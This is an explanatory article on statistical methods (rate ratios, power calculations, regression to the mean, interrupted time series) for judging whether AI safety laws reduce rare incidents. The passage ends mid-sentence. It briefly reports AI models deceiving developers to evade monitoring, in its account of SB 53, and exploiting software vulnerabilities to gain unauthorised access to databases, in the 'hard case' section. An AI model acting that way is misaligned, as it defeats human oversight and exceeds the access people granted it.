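# Evaluating the Causal Effect of AI Safety Regulation When Few Incidents Are Observed

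## What would it mean for an AI safety law to have reduced incidents?

An AI safety law places duties on the companies that build or deploy AI systems, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities, publishing a plan for managing its risks, or telling a government office when something goes wrong. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have adopted such laws for the most capable models. Legislators justify these laws at least partly by the harm they should prevent, so someone will eventually ask whether they prevented any. Researchers in public health, road safety and workplace safety have asked the same question about other laws for decades, and they developed most of the methods for answering it. These methods work best on frequent events, but few AI incidents have been recorded so far.

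An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, or did something that a law or a database defines as reportable. Legal definitions differ, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares several of them. The EU's AI Act counts a "serious incident" only when harm has occurred, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. California's SB 53 also counts some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring and so raises the risk of catastrophe, even if nobody is hurt. The same event can therefore count as an incident under California's law but not under the EU's.

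### The effect of a law, and the number nobody sees

The effect of a law on incidents is the difference between the number that occurred with the law in force and the number that would have occurred over the same period without it. Evaluators call the situation without the law the counterfactual. Suppose six incidents occur in the year after a law takes effect. That count alone doesn't show the law's effect. If ten incidents would have occurred without the law, it prevented four. If six would have occurred anyway, it had no effect, and if only four would have occurred, it caused two more.

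Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, wrote this idea down in a notation that builds on the work of the statistician Donald Rubin. Take a unit u, which could be a person, a machine or a state. Let Y_t(u) be the outcome if the unit receives the treatment t, and Y_c(u) the outcome if it receives the alternative c. The causal effect is then

Y_t(u) − Y_c(u).

Nobody can observe the same unit's outcomes both with and without an intervention, which Holland named the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. A schoolchild who spends a year on a new arithmetic course cannot spend the same year on the old one, and nobody can observe California in 2026 both with and without its law.

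People get around this problem all the time, as in Holland's example of a light switch. Someone who flicks the switch and sees the lamp come on feels sure of both outcomes, having just seen the room dark. That confidence rests on an assumption Holland calls temporal stability, which here means that the room would have stayed dark if no one had touched the switch. The inference would fail if the lamp had been flickering by itself all evening. Anyone who compares incidents before and after a law similarly assumes that the incident rate would have stayed the same without the law, though incident rates are much less stable than a lamp.

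Holland also insists that an effect is always relative to some alternative, so an evaluation of an AI law needs to specify what "without the law" means. It could mean that companies take no precautions, or that they continue the safety policies they had already adopted voluntarily. The same law will look more effective compared with the first alternative than with the second. Choosing and defending the alternative is hard in any field. *Retrospective analysis of US federal environmental regulation*, which covers 34 outcomes of 24 rules, describes establishing a credible counterfactual as the hardest part of reviewing a rule after the fact.

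### Why evaluators end up comparing periods

The cleanest way to estimate a counterfactual is to assign the treatment at random. With many units, the treated and untreated groups will be similar on average, so the untreated group will show roughly what would have happened to the treated group without the treatment. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compares 409 workplaces that California's workplace safety agency had randomly selected for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not selected. Only the inspections were randomized, since the safety rules applied to both groups.

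Legislators almost never randomize which companies a law applies to. The law binds every company in its scope from the same date, so there is no untreated group inside the jurisdiction. *WHO Regional Office for Europe's Natural Experiment Studies Project* (Snell, Reeves and colleagues, 2018) points out that trials of laws and taxes are often neither feasible nor ethical beyond small pilots. It estimates that fewer than one in ten measures against chronic disease, such as tobacco controls and sugar taxes, are evaluated in the real world. *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions* (Craig, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) adds that decision makers who have already committed to a policy may find an explicit experiment unattractive.

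Evaluators therefore need a stand-in for what would have happened without the law. When Scotland set a minimum price for alcohol in 2018, evaluators compared its trends in alcohol-related deaths and hospital admissions with those of England, which had no such policy. Often no comparable place exists, and evaluators have to use the place's own past instead. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) illustrates this with the Italian ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. It extends the pre-ban trend in hospital admissions for acute heart problems past that date and treats the extended line as the counterfactual. Admissions after the ban were about 11% lower than the model predicted they would have been without it.

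### Rates, chance and the size of the record

An invented example is enough to introduce the vocabulary. Suppose that a state passes a law on AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, and that its records look like this:

| | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Length of record | 24 months | 12 months |
| Incidents | 12 | 6 |
| Hours of agent use | 60 million | 60 million |
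| Incidents per month | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Incidents per million hours | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The pre-period is the 24 months before the law, and the post-period is the 12 months after it. Exposure is the amount of activity that could have produced incidents. Here it is 60 million hours in each period, because people used agents twice as much per month after the law took effect. The incident rate is incidents divided by exposure, which was 12/60 = 0.2 per million hours before the law and 6/60 = 0.1 after it. The rate ratio is the later rate divided by the earlier one, 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, so the rate halved.

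Without the usage figures, an evaluator would have to divide by time, and would find one incident every two months in both periods, a rate ratio of 1, and conclude that nothing had changed. With the usage figures, and assuming the rate per hour would have stayed at 0.2 without the law, the evaluator would expect 12 incidents in the post-period and conclude that the law prevented six. That assumption is temporal stability again, and nothing in the table can confirm it.

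Incident counts also vary by chance. If incidents occur independently at a given average rate, their count follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, is therefore the square root of the mean. If the average is 12 incidents per period, the standard deviation is √12, or about 3.5, and roughly seven in ten periods would have between 9 and 15 incidents even if the underlying danger did not change. Real incidents often cluster, which makes the counts vary more.

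A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range of values that fit the data reasonably well. A method that produces 95% intervals will capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions. For 12 incidents before the law and 6 after, with equal exposure, the 95% interval for the rate ratio runs from about 0.15 to 1.44, so the data are compatible with anything from an 85% fall in the rate to a 44% rise. If there were 120 incidents before and 60 after, the ratio would still be 0.5, but the interval would shrink to roughly 0.4 to 0.7. The Italian data had between 600 and 1,100 admissions every month, which allowed Lopez Bernal and colleagues to estimate a ratio of 0.894 with an interval of 0.864 to 0.925, narrow enough to distinguish an 11% fall from no fall.

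Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Suppose the invented law halves the true incident rate, so the expected counts are 12 and 6. A standard exact test at the usual 5% threshold would detect the change a little over one time in five. The rest of the time, the evaluator would report "no significant effect" even though the law had halved the rate.

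### Compliance, conduct and harm

Arguments about whether a law "works" often confuse compliance, changes in conduct and reductions in harm. A company complies if it does what the law requires. Its conduct has changed if it builds, tests or releases systems differently than it would have without the law. Harm has fallen if fewer incidents occur than would have occurred without the law. A developer that published a safety plan before any statute required one can comply fully without changing its conduct. A developer can also change its conduct by testing far more carefully for one danger, without reducing harm, if the incidents have other causes.

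All three were measured for a British law on painkillers. In September 1998 the United Kingdom limited packs of paracetamol (acetaminophen), a frequent cause of fatal poisoning, to 16 tablets in ordinary shops and 32 in pharmacies. Compliance was patchy. Buckley and Gunnell (2007), in *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?*, cite a London study from three years later in which 46% of overdose patients had bought potentially toxic amounts in ways that went against the spirit of the rules. Conduct still seems to have changed, at least in England and Wales, where *Impact of different pack sizes of paracetamol* reports smaller overdoses; there was no such change in Scotland. As for harm, deaths in England and Wales fell from an average of 212 a year in the six years before the law to 154 a year in the six years after it.

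A 27% fall in paracetamol deaths is evidence that the law worked only if deaths would have fallen by less without it. Morgan, Griffiths and Majeed (2007), in *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning*, compared the fall with trends in deaths from other drugs and in suicides by other means. They found no consistent sign that paracetamol deaths had fallen by more, and concluded that the law may have had no effect. Buckley and Gunnell disagreed. The law had also restricted aspirin, so a fall in aspirin deaths was, if anything, evidence in its favour. Newer antidepressants were less toxic in overdose and catalytic converters had made car exhaust less deadly, which would reduce deaths in the comparison groups regardless of the law. They added that failing to rule out chance does not prove that a law did nothing. Their point about aspirin is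 strong. Their other explanations are plausible, but they did not test them. Data on about 2,200 deaths over twelve years had not been enough to settle whether the law worked.

Even compliance with AI laws can be hard to establish. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) collects the views of critics who think compliance with the EU's AI Act will be difficult or impossible to measure, because experts have not agreed on benchmarks for ideas such as bias and interpretability (how far people can understand a system's workings). Conduct can also change in the opposite direction from the one a law intends. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) follows one forum after a bill passed and the large site MrDeepfakes shut down. Over the next 29 weeks, the forum's deepfake section received on average 737 more posts a week than the estimated counterfactual.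 The rise seems to have begun before the bill passed, and some of it may be users moving from the closed site. Posts on a single forum also measure conduct in only one place, so total harm could have risen or fallen.

Legislators write some laws primarily to gather information, so a fall in incidents is not the only result to look for. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, describe SB 53 as a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures". Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, explain that governments may lock in ineffective rules if they act too early or leave people exposed if they wait, and that better evidence makes the choice easier. The early tests of such a law are whether officials learn about dangers they would otherwise have missed, and whether that knowledge changes later decisions. It is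 still fair to expect fewer incidents eventually, because the information protects people only if someone acts on it. Testing for either better information or fewer incidents takes planning. The OECD's *Regulating for effectiveness* calls any new rule "an experiment", yet it finds that fewer than half of the organisation's member countries build benchmarks and performance indicators into their rules at the design stage.

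### Why AI is a hard case

The most obvious difficulty is that few incidents have been recorded. It is also unsettled how to count them, and Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) tested 17 events in the history of autonomous vehicles, eight of them regulatory actions, and found no statistically significant effect from any of them after correcting for the number of tests. The systems also change fast, which undermines temporal stability. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues recount that in the year after SB 53 passed, AI models found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases, so last year's incident rate is a poor guide to what this year's would have been without the law. Only a small number of companies train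 frontier models, so assigning the law by lottery would do little to make the groups comparable, and one company's decision to delay a release could noticeably change the total incident count in the month a law takes effect.

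## What can a comparison of incident counts before and after a law show?

The simplest way to evaluate a law is to compare the incident rate before it took effect with the rate afterwards. This requires only the number of incidents in each period and the length of each period, and there may be little other data in the first years of an AI law. The comparison can show whether the rate changed by more than chance would easily produce, but it can't establish that the law caused the change.

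### Testing whether the rate changed

Suppose y0 incidents occur in a time t0 before the law, and y1 incidents in a time t1 after it. If both are Poisson counts, with an incident rate of λ0 before the law and λ1 after it, the expected counts are λ0t0 and λ1t1. The evaluator wants to know whether λ0 and λ1 could be equal. But if they are equal, the probability of any pair of counts depends on their common value, which is unknown.

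Krishnamoorthy and Thomson (2004), in *A more powerful test for comparing two Poisson means*, trace the usual way round this obstacle to a 1940 paper by Przyborowski and Wilenski, whose example was a purchase of clover seed. A sample taken before shipping contained no weed seeds, a sample of the same size taken on arrival contained three, and the buyer wanted to know whether that could be luck. The method treats the total, n = y0 + y1, as given and considers only how it divides between the two samples, or here between the two periods. Dividing the Poisson probability of the two counts by the Poisson probability of their total leaves

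P(y1 given n) = n!/(y0! y1!) × p^y1 × (1 − p)^y0, where p = λ1t1/(λ0t0 + λ1t1).

This is a binomial distribution, which also describes the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. If the law changed nothing, λ0 and λ1 are equal and cancel out, so that

p = t1/(t0 + t1).

The calculation no longer depends on the unknown incident rate. If that rate was constant, each incident was equally likely to happen at any point in the record, so its chance of happening after the law is the share of the record after the law.

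Take a state that recorded 6 incidents in the 36 months before a law and 1 in the 12 months after it. The rate was 6/36, or 0.167 a month, and then 1/12, or 0.083 a month. The rate ratio is 0.5, and a supporter of the law could truthfully announce that the incident rate had halved. There were 7 incidents in all, and p = 12/48 = 0.25. The binomial formula gives these probabilities:

| Incidents in the 12 months after the law | Probability if the rate did not change |
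|---|---|
| 0 | 13.3% |
| 1 | 31.1% |
| 2 | 31.1% |
| 3 | 17.3% |
| 4 or more | 7.1% |

The one-sided p-value is the probability, if the law had no effect, of a result at least as favourable to the law as the one observed. Here that means 0 or 1 incidents in the final year, and the p-value is just under 0.45. One more incident that year would have made the rate ratio exactly 1.

A two-sided p-value also allows for the possibility that the law made things worse. Fay (2022), in *Testing the Ratio of Two Poisson Rates*, doubles the smaller one-sided value, which gives 0.89 in this example. Other conventions can give different results when counts are small. Fay compares 2 events in one group with 9 in another observed for a similar time. Doubling gives p = 0.050, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, while a common alternative gives 0.033. An evaluator of an AI law should therefore choose the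 convention before seeing the data, since a software setting could decide whether the main result is "significant".

The same test works with exposure instead of time. If people used AI agents twice as much per month after the law, the 12 months after it count as 24, and p becomes 24/60 = 0.4. The rate ratio falls to 0.25 and the one-sided p-value to about 0.16. This result favors the law more, but chance could still easily produce it.

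### The rate ratio and its margin of error

To estimate how large the effect might be, an evaluator needs the rate ratio, (y1/t1)/(y0/t0), and an interval around it, because a p-value does not measure the size of an effect.

Ratios are lopsided, since a fall can go no lower than 0 while a rise has no upper limit, so statisticians work with the logarithm of the ratio. Gu, Ng and colleagues, in *Testing the Ratio of Two Poisson Rates*, give the approximate standard error of this logarithm, meaning its typical distance from the true value, as

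√(1/y0 + 1/y1).

The standard error of the log rate ratio depends only on the incident counts, not on the lengths of the periods. For 6 incidents before the law and 1 after, it is √(1/6 + 1), or about 1.08, and nearly all of that comes from the single incident after the law. The logarithm of the estimated rate ratio, 0.5, is −0.69. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back from logarithms gives an approximate 95% interval for the rate ratio of 0.06 to 4.2.

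That approximation is rough when a count is as small as 1. An exact interval comes from the binomial distribution. An evaluator first finds the range of p that is compatible with 1 incident out of 7 falling after the law, which is 0.0036 to 0.579. Fay shows how to turn each end of that range into a rate ratio by rearranging the formula for p:

rate ratio = (t0/t1) × p/(1 − p).

With t0/t1 = 3, the exact 95% interval runs from about 0.01 to 4.1.

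At the usual standard, the data rule out only an increase to more than about 4.1 times the old rate or a fall of more than about 99%. They are consistent with the law having had no effect, with an opponent's claim that it tripled the rate, and with a supporter's claim that it cut the rate by 90%.

Some values in the interval fit the data better than others. If the law halved the rate, the chance that exactly 1 of the 7 incidents would fall in the last 12 months is about 40%. If it had no effect, the chance is 31%. The data therefore favour a halving over no effect by a factor of only about 1.3, which should barely change anyone's prior opinion. They favour no effect over a quadrupling by a factor of about 13.

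### How many incidents a useful comparison needs

An evaluator can calculate in advance how many incidents are needed to detect an effect of a given size. The calculation is easiest when the periods before and after the law are equally long. Most real evaluations of new laws will have a much shorter period after the law, which makes an effect harder to detect. Let μ0 be the number of incidents expected in each period without the law, and μ1 the number expected in the second period if the law works.

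The square root of a Poisson count has a variance of about 1/4 whatever the mean, provided the mean isn't very small. The difference between the square roots of two independent such counts therefore has a variance of about 1/2 and a standard deviation of about 0.707.

To reach significance at the two-sided 5% level, the observed difference has to exceed 1.96 standard deviations. For that to happen in 80% of studies, the true difference has to lie a further 0.84 standard deviations beyond the threshold. This gives

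√μ0 − √μ1 = (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.707 = 1.98.

If the law halves the rate, μ1 = μ0/2, so √μ1 = 0.707 × √μ0, and the left-hand side becomes 0.293 × √μ0. Then

√μ0 = 1.98/0.293 = 6.76, and μ0 = 46.

An evaluator would need about 46 expected incidents in the pre-period, and a post-period long enough to produce another 46 without the law, or 23 if the law halves the rate. The state in the worked example recorded 2 incidents a year. At that rate, the evaluator would need 23 years of data before the law and 23 after it. With the state's existing record, the one-sided test would reach the 5% threshold in fewer than 2 of 100 such comparisons, even if the law did halve the rate.

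Smaller effects need far more data. The same formula gives these figures:

| True fall in the incident rate | Expected incidents per period without the law |
|---|---|
| 75% | 16 |
| 50% | 46 |
| 25% | 219 |
| 10% | 1,490 |

These figures are, if anything, slightly too low. Krishnamoorthy and Thomson calculated the power of the exact test directly for a one-sided 5% threshold, and found that expected counts of 40 and 20 are enough to detect a halving with 80% power. The square-root formula gives 36 and 18 for the same case. Gu and colleagues found that 90% power requires 54 and 27. If incidents tend to cluster, so that the variance of the counts is twice their mean, the required number roughly doubles, to about 92 per period for a halving.

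A better test would help only a little. The exact test is cautious, and in simulations by Gu and colleagues it often raised false alarms less than 4% of the time when the nominal rate was 5%. Krishnamoorthy and Thomson propose a less cautious test, which gives a p-value of 0.09 for the clover seed, compared with 0.25 from the exact test. That difference matters when there are only three weed seeds, but in their tables both tests need the same amount of data to detect a halving with 80% power.

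Road-safety researchers face the same problem, but they can collect more events by adding sites. When planning its *Safety Evaluation of Intersection Conflict Warning Systems* (2016), the Federal Highway Administration calculated how much data it would need to evaluate devices that warn drivers about traffic on the crossing road. At intersections on two-lane roads, with about 3.3 crashes a year each, detecting a 40% fall in crashes would take 13 intersection-years of data from before the installation, along with an equal number of comparison sites. Detecting a 10% fall would take 564. For rear-end crashes, which happened about once every four years per intersection, detecting a 10% fall would take 6,788. Both figures for a 10% fall amount to about 1,860 crashes, so the requirement depends on the number of crashes, and their rarity only affects how long it takes to collect them. The agency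 could reach that number by adding intersections, and had 360 intersection-years of earlier data for two-lane roads alone, whereas an evaluation of a California law has only one site.

### What the totals leave out

Even a clear statistical result would establish only that the rate changed. The test uses just the two totals, so it gives the same answer for very different histories. If the six incidents in the worked example came as three, two and one in successive years, the single incident in the fourth year would either continue a decline that began well before the law or mark the point where it levelled off. If they came as one, two and three, the drop to a single incident would look like a sharp break with the past. The rate ratio (0.5) and every other number calculated so far are the same in both cases.

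The difference between the two counts also includes the effect of anything else that changed the count at about the same time. A large developer might withdraw a risky product for commercial reasons in the month the law takes effect, or a database might lose the staff who looked for incidents. Even with thousands of incidents, the evaluator would get only a very precise estimate of the combined effect of the law, the withdrawn product and the missing staff.

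### Laws that follow a bad year

Incident counts can also fall after a law passes even when the underlying danger is constant and nothing else changes. A year with unusually many incidents is partly the result of bad luck, and there is no reason for that luck to carry over, so the next year tends to be more ordinary. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Legislators often act after a run of incidents, when the next year is likely to look better anyway.

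Road engineers usually choose roads for treatment because of their bad accident records, so they ran into this problem early. Accident counts from two successive years on Ontario's highways show how large the effect can be. The 374 one-kilometre sections with exactly four accidents in the first year averaged 2.4 in the second, a fall of 41%. The 12,859 sections with no accidents in the first year averaged 0.4 in the second. The average across all sections rose slightly, from 0.71 to 0.75. Some of the four-accident sections may have been repaired, but repairs can't explain the increase on sections that had no accidents in the first year.

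Regression to the mean tends to be larger for rarer and more severe events. De Pauw, Daniels and colleagues followed intersections for three years in which they received no safety measures. They estimated the effect at almost 9% for injury crashes as a whole and 37% for the most severe ones. This is a problem for evaluators of AI laws, who care most about severe incidents and have very few of them.

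For example, suppose that AI incidents occur at a constant average rate of 2 a year, and that legislators pass a law after the first year with 4 or more. About one year in seven has that many by chance, and those years average 4.5 incidents. The year after the law will still average 2. Comparing these averages gives a fall of 56%, even though the law had no effect.

Using a longer pre-period reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the evaluator also includes the two years before the bad year, each with 3 incidents or fewer, the three years average 2.6 incidents a year, and the useless law still appears to have cut incidents by 22%. Data from rural roads in Israel show the same pattern. Accidents fell by 40% the next year on sections picked for having at least one accident in a single year, and by 14% on sections picked for averaging at least one a year over six years.

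### The empirical Bayes correction

Road-safety researchers have a standard remedy, which owes much to the engineer Ezra Hauer. They replace the raw count from before the treatment with an estimate of the site's long-run average, which combines the site's own record with the average for similar sites. Hauer, Harwood and colleagues write in *Estimating Safety by the Empirical Bayes Method* that this corrects for regression to the mean and gives more precise estimates than two or three years of a site's accident records alone.

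*Beyond Empirical Bayes* (2026) sets out the formula. Let y be the number of crashes on a road in the year before treatment, and μ the average number for similar roads. The estimate of the road's true average is

w × μ + (1 − w) × y, where w = 1/(1 + μ/φ).

The number φ describes how close the similar roads' true averages are to one another. If they are nearly identical, φ is large and w is close to 1. An unusual count on one road is then probably luck, so the estimate stays near the group average. The more the true averages differ, the smaller φ is and the more weight the road's own record gets. The weight w is the share of the variation between the roads' counts that comes from chance rather than from real differences in danger.

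In the paper's example, similar roads average 4 crashes a year, this road had 12, and φ is 5. So w = 1/(1 + 4/5) = 5/9, and the estimate is

(5/9) × 4 + (4/9) × 12 = 7.6 crashes a year.

The road is more dangerous than similar roads, but less dangerous than it looked in its worst year. Suppose engineers then install a new signal and the road has 7 crashes the following year. That is a fall of 42% from the raw count of 12, but only 7% from the corrected figure of 7.6. With counts this small, a 7% fall cannot be distinguished from no change.

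Corrections of this kind have changed conclusions in practice. An evaluation of Britain's speed camera programme applied the method to some of its sites, and TransportXtra's *If we want safer roads we need higher standards in casualty data* reports that the estimated fall in fatal and serious collisions shrank from 50% to 20%. The sites were few and perhaps unrepresentative, so the exact figures may not hold for the whole programme. Elvik (1997), in *Evaluations of Road Accident Blackspot Treatment*, found that the more alternative explanations a study of repairs to dangerous stretches of road accounted for, the smaller the benefit it found. According to *Redesigning Black Spots in Traffic*, of the 36 before-and-after studies Elvik analysed, those that controlled for nothing found falls of around 50–90%, while those that controlled for trends, regression to the mean and the movement of crashes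 to nearby roads found no statistically significant effect. Elvik later observed that researchers did not fully understand the importance of regression to the mean until about 1980, so much of what they believed about road safety before then may have rested on uncorrected studies.

An effect can remain after correction. Newcastle University's *Road Safety Enforcement review* (2025) compared five years before and after the deployment of mobile cameras in North Yorkshire and York. It attributed a 36% fall in casualties to the cameras after allowing for regression to the mean and for trends.

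Applying the method to an AI law is harder because μ and φ are estimated from a large group of similar sites. Ontario has thousands of comparable stretches of highway, but a state with a frontier AI law has no such comparison group, since the same few companies supply the same models almost everywhere and incidents in different states are not independent. An evaluator could guess μ and φ, but the accuracy of the correction would then depend on the accuracy of the guess.

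A cruder option is to calculate the earlier rate without the incidents that prompted the law. In the calculation above, this means dropping the bad year and using the two before it. That overcorrects. Legislators saw no reason to act in those two years, so the years average only 1.6 incidents, and the law, which has no effect, appears to have raised the rate by 27%. Reporting the result with and without the bad year would at least show how much it depends on that choice.

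Evaluators also have to decide which incidents prompted the law, and people can dispute such decisions even for speed cameras. TransportXtra's *DfT endorses new method to measure speed camera impacts* reports that Richard Allsop, who has evaluated British cameras, lowered his estimate of the fall in fatal and serious collisions from 27% to 22% after changing his assumption about which years of collisions officials had looked at when they chose the sites. Those officials at least had site-selection rules that mentioned past collisions, whereas legislators may act because of one notorious incident, a cluster of minor ones, or a forecast of dangers that have not yet appeared. In the last case, recent incidents did not affect the timing of the law, so regression to the mean is not a reason to distrust the comparison.

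The argument also assumes that a bad year is mostly bad luck. With AI, it may instead be the first sign of a lasting increase in danger, because a new kind of system has come into wide use. Incidents would then stay high or keep rising without the law, so a flat count afterwards could mean the law worked. An evaluator can't distinguish these situations using only two totals, and has to look at how the incident rate was changing in the months before the law.

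## How does an interrupted time series separate a law's effect from an existing trend?

An interrupted time series extends the trend from before a law and compares it with the incidents observed afterward. Because this method uses the order of the months, which a comparison of totals ignores, it can reveal an effect that the totals would miss or show that an apparent effect is an old trend continuing. But it needs several times as many incidents as a comparison of totals, and it assumes that the old trend would have continued without the law.

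### The regression model

The usual technique is segmented regression, which fits one line to the months before the law and another to the months after it. In its linear form the model is

Y = b0 + b1 × time + b2 × law + b3 × time since law.

Y is the expected number of incidents in a month. "Time" counts the months from the start of the record, "law" is 0 before the law takes effect and 1 afterwards, and "time since law" stays at 0 until the law takes effect and then counts the months from that date. Here is what each coefficient means, with invented values for a law that takes effect after 24 months:

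| Coefficient | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| b0 | Incidents per month at the start of the record | 10 |
| b1 | Monthly growth before the law | 0.5 |
| b2 | Level change: the immediate jump at the law's date | −4 |
| b3 | Slope change: the difference in monthly growth after the law | −0.2 |

In the law's first month, the old trend would have produced 10 + 0.5 × 24 = 22 incidents, and the model predicts 22 − 4 = 18. Eleven months later, the old trend would have produced 27.5, but the reduction has grown to 4 + 0.2 × 11 = 6.2, so the model predicts 21.3.

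The number of incidents averted is the sum of these monthly gaps. Over the first twelve months it is

12 × 4 + 0.2 × (0 + 1 + ... + 11) = 48 + 13.2 = 61.

The old trend would have produced 297 incidents in that year, so the law prevented about 21% of them. The average monthly count still rose, from 15.75 before the law to 19.65 after it. Comparing these averages alone would suggest that the law increased incidents by 25%.

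The level change alone can mislead. If b3 were +0.5 instead of −0.2, the gap would close after eight months, and incidents would then exceed the old trend. An evaluator should therefore report the incidents averted over a stated period as well as the two coefficients.

A small error in the equation can also change the conclusion. Some researchers multiply b3 by the time since the start of the record instead of the time since the law. The fitted lines are the same, but b2 then measures the gap between them at the start of the record, years before the law existed. The original tutorial by Lopez Bernal and colleagues used this equation, and Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2020) replaced it in their *Corrigendum to* the tutorial. Wang, Nonzee and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretation of coefficients in segmented regression for interrupted time series analyses*, show the difference using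 the tutorial's data on hospital admissions in Sicily. The true level change was a fall of 0.25 admissions per 1,000 people (p = 0.002). The coefficient from the older equation was −0.29 (p = 0.18), so anyone who took it for the level change would have reported no significant effect. *Design and statistical analysis reporting among interrupted time series studies* found that 15 of the 60 drug studies that published their model and explained its coefficients misread the coefficient this way.

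### The version for counts

A straight line can fall below zero, but an incident count cannot. *Reported clinical breast examination activity in Bangladesh, 2019–2025* warns that its linear model can produce negative values in months with little activity, and a record of AI incidents would have many such months. Evaluators of rare events therefore usually model the logarithm of the expected count:

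log(expected count) = log(exposure) + b0 + b1 × time + b2 × law + b3 × time since law.

The exposure term's coefficient is fixed at 1, so doubling the hours of use doubles the expected number of incidents. The other terms now describe percentage changes in the incident rate. If b2 is −0.22, the rate ratio at the law's date is e^−0.22, or 0.80, which is an immediate fall of 20%. If b3 is −0.02, the ratio then shrinks by 2% each month and reaches about 0.63 after a year. To find the incidents averted in any month, the evaluator multiplies the count expected without the law by one minus that month's ratio.

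The linear form assumes incidents would have grown by the same number each month, and the count form assumes the rate would have grown by the same percentage. For a fast-growing series, these assumptions can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a state records 10, 20 and 40 incidents in the three years before a law and 60 in the year after it, with constant exposure. A straight line through the first three counts projects 53 incidents for the fourth year, so the law appears to have increased incidents by 13%. The count form projects that incidents would have doubled again to 80, so the law appears to have reduced them by 25%.

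### The Sicilian smoking ban

The Sicilian data show the method on a series with plenty of events. Lopez Bernal and colleagues used 59 months of hospital admissions for acute coronary events, such as heart attacks, of which 36 came before the ban on smoking in indoor public places and 23 after it. Their published data give these averages:

| Year | Average admissions per month |
|---|---|
| 2002 | 757 |
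| 2003 | 811 |
| 2004 | 865 |
| 2005, the first year of the ban | 817 |
| 2006, January to November | 902 |

Before the ban, the average number of patients hospitals admitted each month was growing by 54 every year. At that pace it would have reached 919 in 2005, but the actual figure was 817, or 11% lower. Simply comparing the monthly averages before and after the ban, 811 and 858, would instead show a 6% rise.

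The regression does the same thing month by month and adjusts for changes in the population. Lopez Bernal and colleagues used the count form without a slope change. They had chosen that shape beforehand, because earlier research suggested that the immediate danger from other people's smoke disappears soon after exposure stops. The fitted equation is

log(expected admissions) = log(person-years) − 6.243 + 0.00494 × month − 0.112 × ban.

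Exposure is measured in person-years, so a month in a population of 1.2 million counts as 100,000. The time coefficient means the admission rate grew by 0.5% a month, or about 6% a year. January 2005 was month 37, with about 388,000 person-years. For that month, the equation gives 906 admissions without the ban and 810 with it, and hospitals recorded 831.

The ban's coefficient, −0.112, corresponds to the rate ratio of 0.894 given earlier. Hospitals recorded 19,723 admissions in the 23 months after the ban. Dividing that number by 0.894 gives about 22,000 admissions expected without the ban, so on this model the ban prevented about 2,300.

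### When does "after" begin?

Italy's smoking ban had an unusually clear starting date. It took effect across the country on a single day, and police found fewer than 100 violations in about 6,000 checks during the first year, according to Barone-Adesi, Gasparrini and colleagues (2011), in *Effects of Italian Smoking Regulation on Rates of Hospital Admission*. An AI law might start to change developers' plans when it looks likely to pass, when it passes, when it takes effect, or only when a regulator first penalises a company for breaking it.

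Companies may respond to a law before it takes effect, which evaluators call anticipation. This can bias an interrupted time series more than a comparison of totals. Suppose incidents occur at a steady 10 a month and a law will halve them. Companies prepare early, so the count drops to 5 a month half a year before the law takes effect. An evaluator with data for the 24 months before the effective date has 18 months at 10 and six at 5. A straight line fitted to those months slopes downwards and projects about 54 incidents for the law's first year. The actual count is 60, so the law appears to have caused about six incidents, although it prevented 60 of the 120 that would otherwise have occurred. A comparison of monthly averages would at least show a fall, from 8.75 to 5. Both methods would give the right answer if the evaluator split the data at the month in which companies began to prepare,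 but that month is often uncertain.

Other laws take effect slowly. If a law's testing duties apply only to new models, older models will continue to cause incidents until people stop using them. The effect would then appear as a change in slope, perhaps after a delay, and a statistical model that allows only an immediate jump would understate it. Lopez Bernal and colleagues recommend treating a roll-out period separately. An evaluator can give those months their own segment or leave them out. They also note that the method suits outcomes that respond quickly or after a known delay. Lung cancer would have been a poor measure of the smoking ban because the disease takes many years to develop and the delay varies from person to person.

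Evaluators should make these choices before they look at the outcome data. Suppose someone tests the dates the law passed, took effect and was first enforced, then reports whichever gives the lowest p-value. If the three tests were independent, a useless law would appear to have a significant effect 14% of the time instead of 5%. The tests share much of the same data, so the true rate is between the two. Evaluators can instead name one date in advance and publish the results for the others alongside it.

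### Seasons, clusters and neighbouring months

Heart attacks are more common in winter, so a law can look harmful just because the post-period contains more winter months than the pre-period. Lopez Bernal and colleagues adjusted for this by adding sine and cosine terms that repeat every twelve months, which changed the rate ratio only from 0.894 to 0.885. AI incidents could also be seasonal, for example if students use chatbots less in the summer. Separating a seasonal pattern from a trend takes several years of data.

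The choice of distribution affects the margin of error. The Sicilian counts varied more than a Poisson model allows, a problem called overdispersion. Lopez Bernal and colleagues corrected for it by widening the interval around the unadjusted ratio of 0.894 from 0.864–0.925 to 0.839–0.953, which implies that the variance of the monthly counts was about three and a half times their mean. The ban still appeared to reduce admissions, but with the wider interval a smaller effect could easily have become statistically insignificant.

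Another remedy is the negative binomial model, in which a count with mean μ has variance

μ + α × μ².

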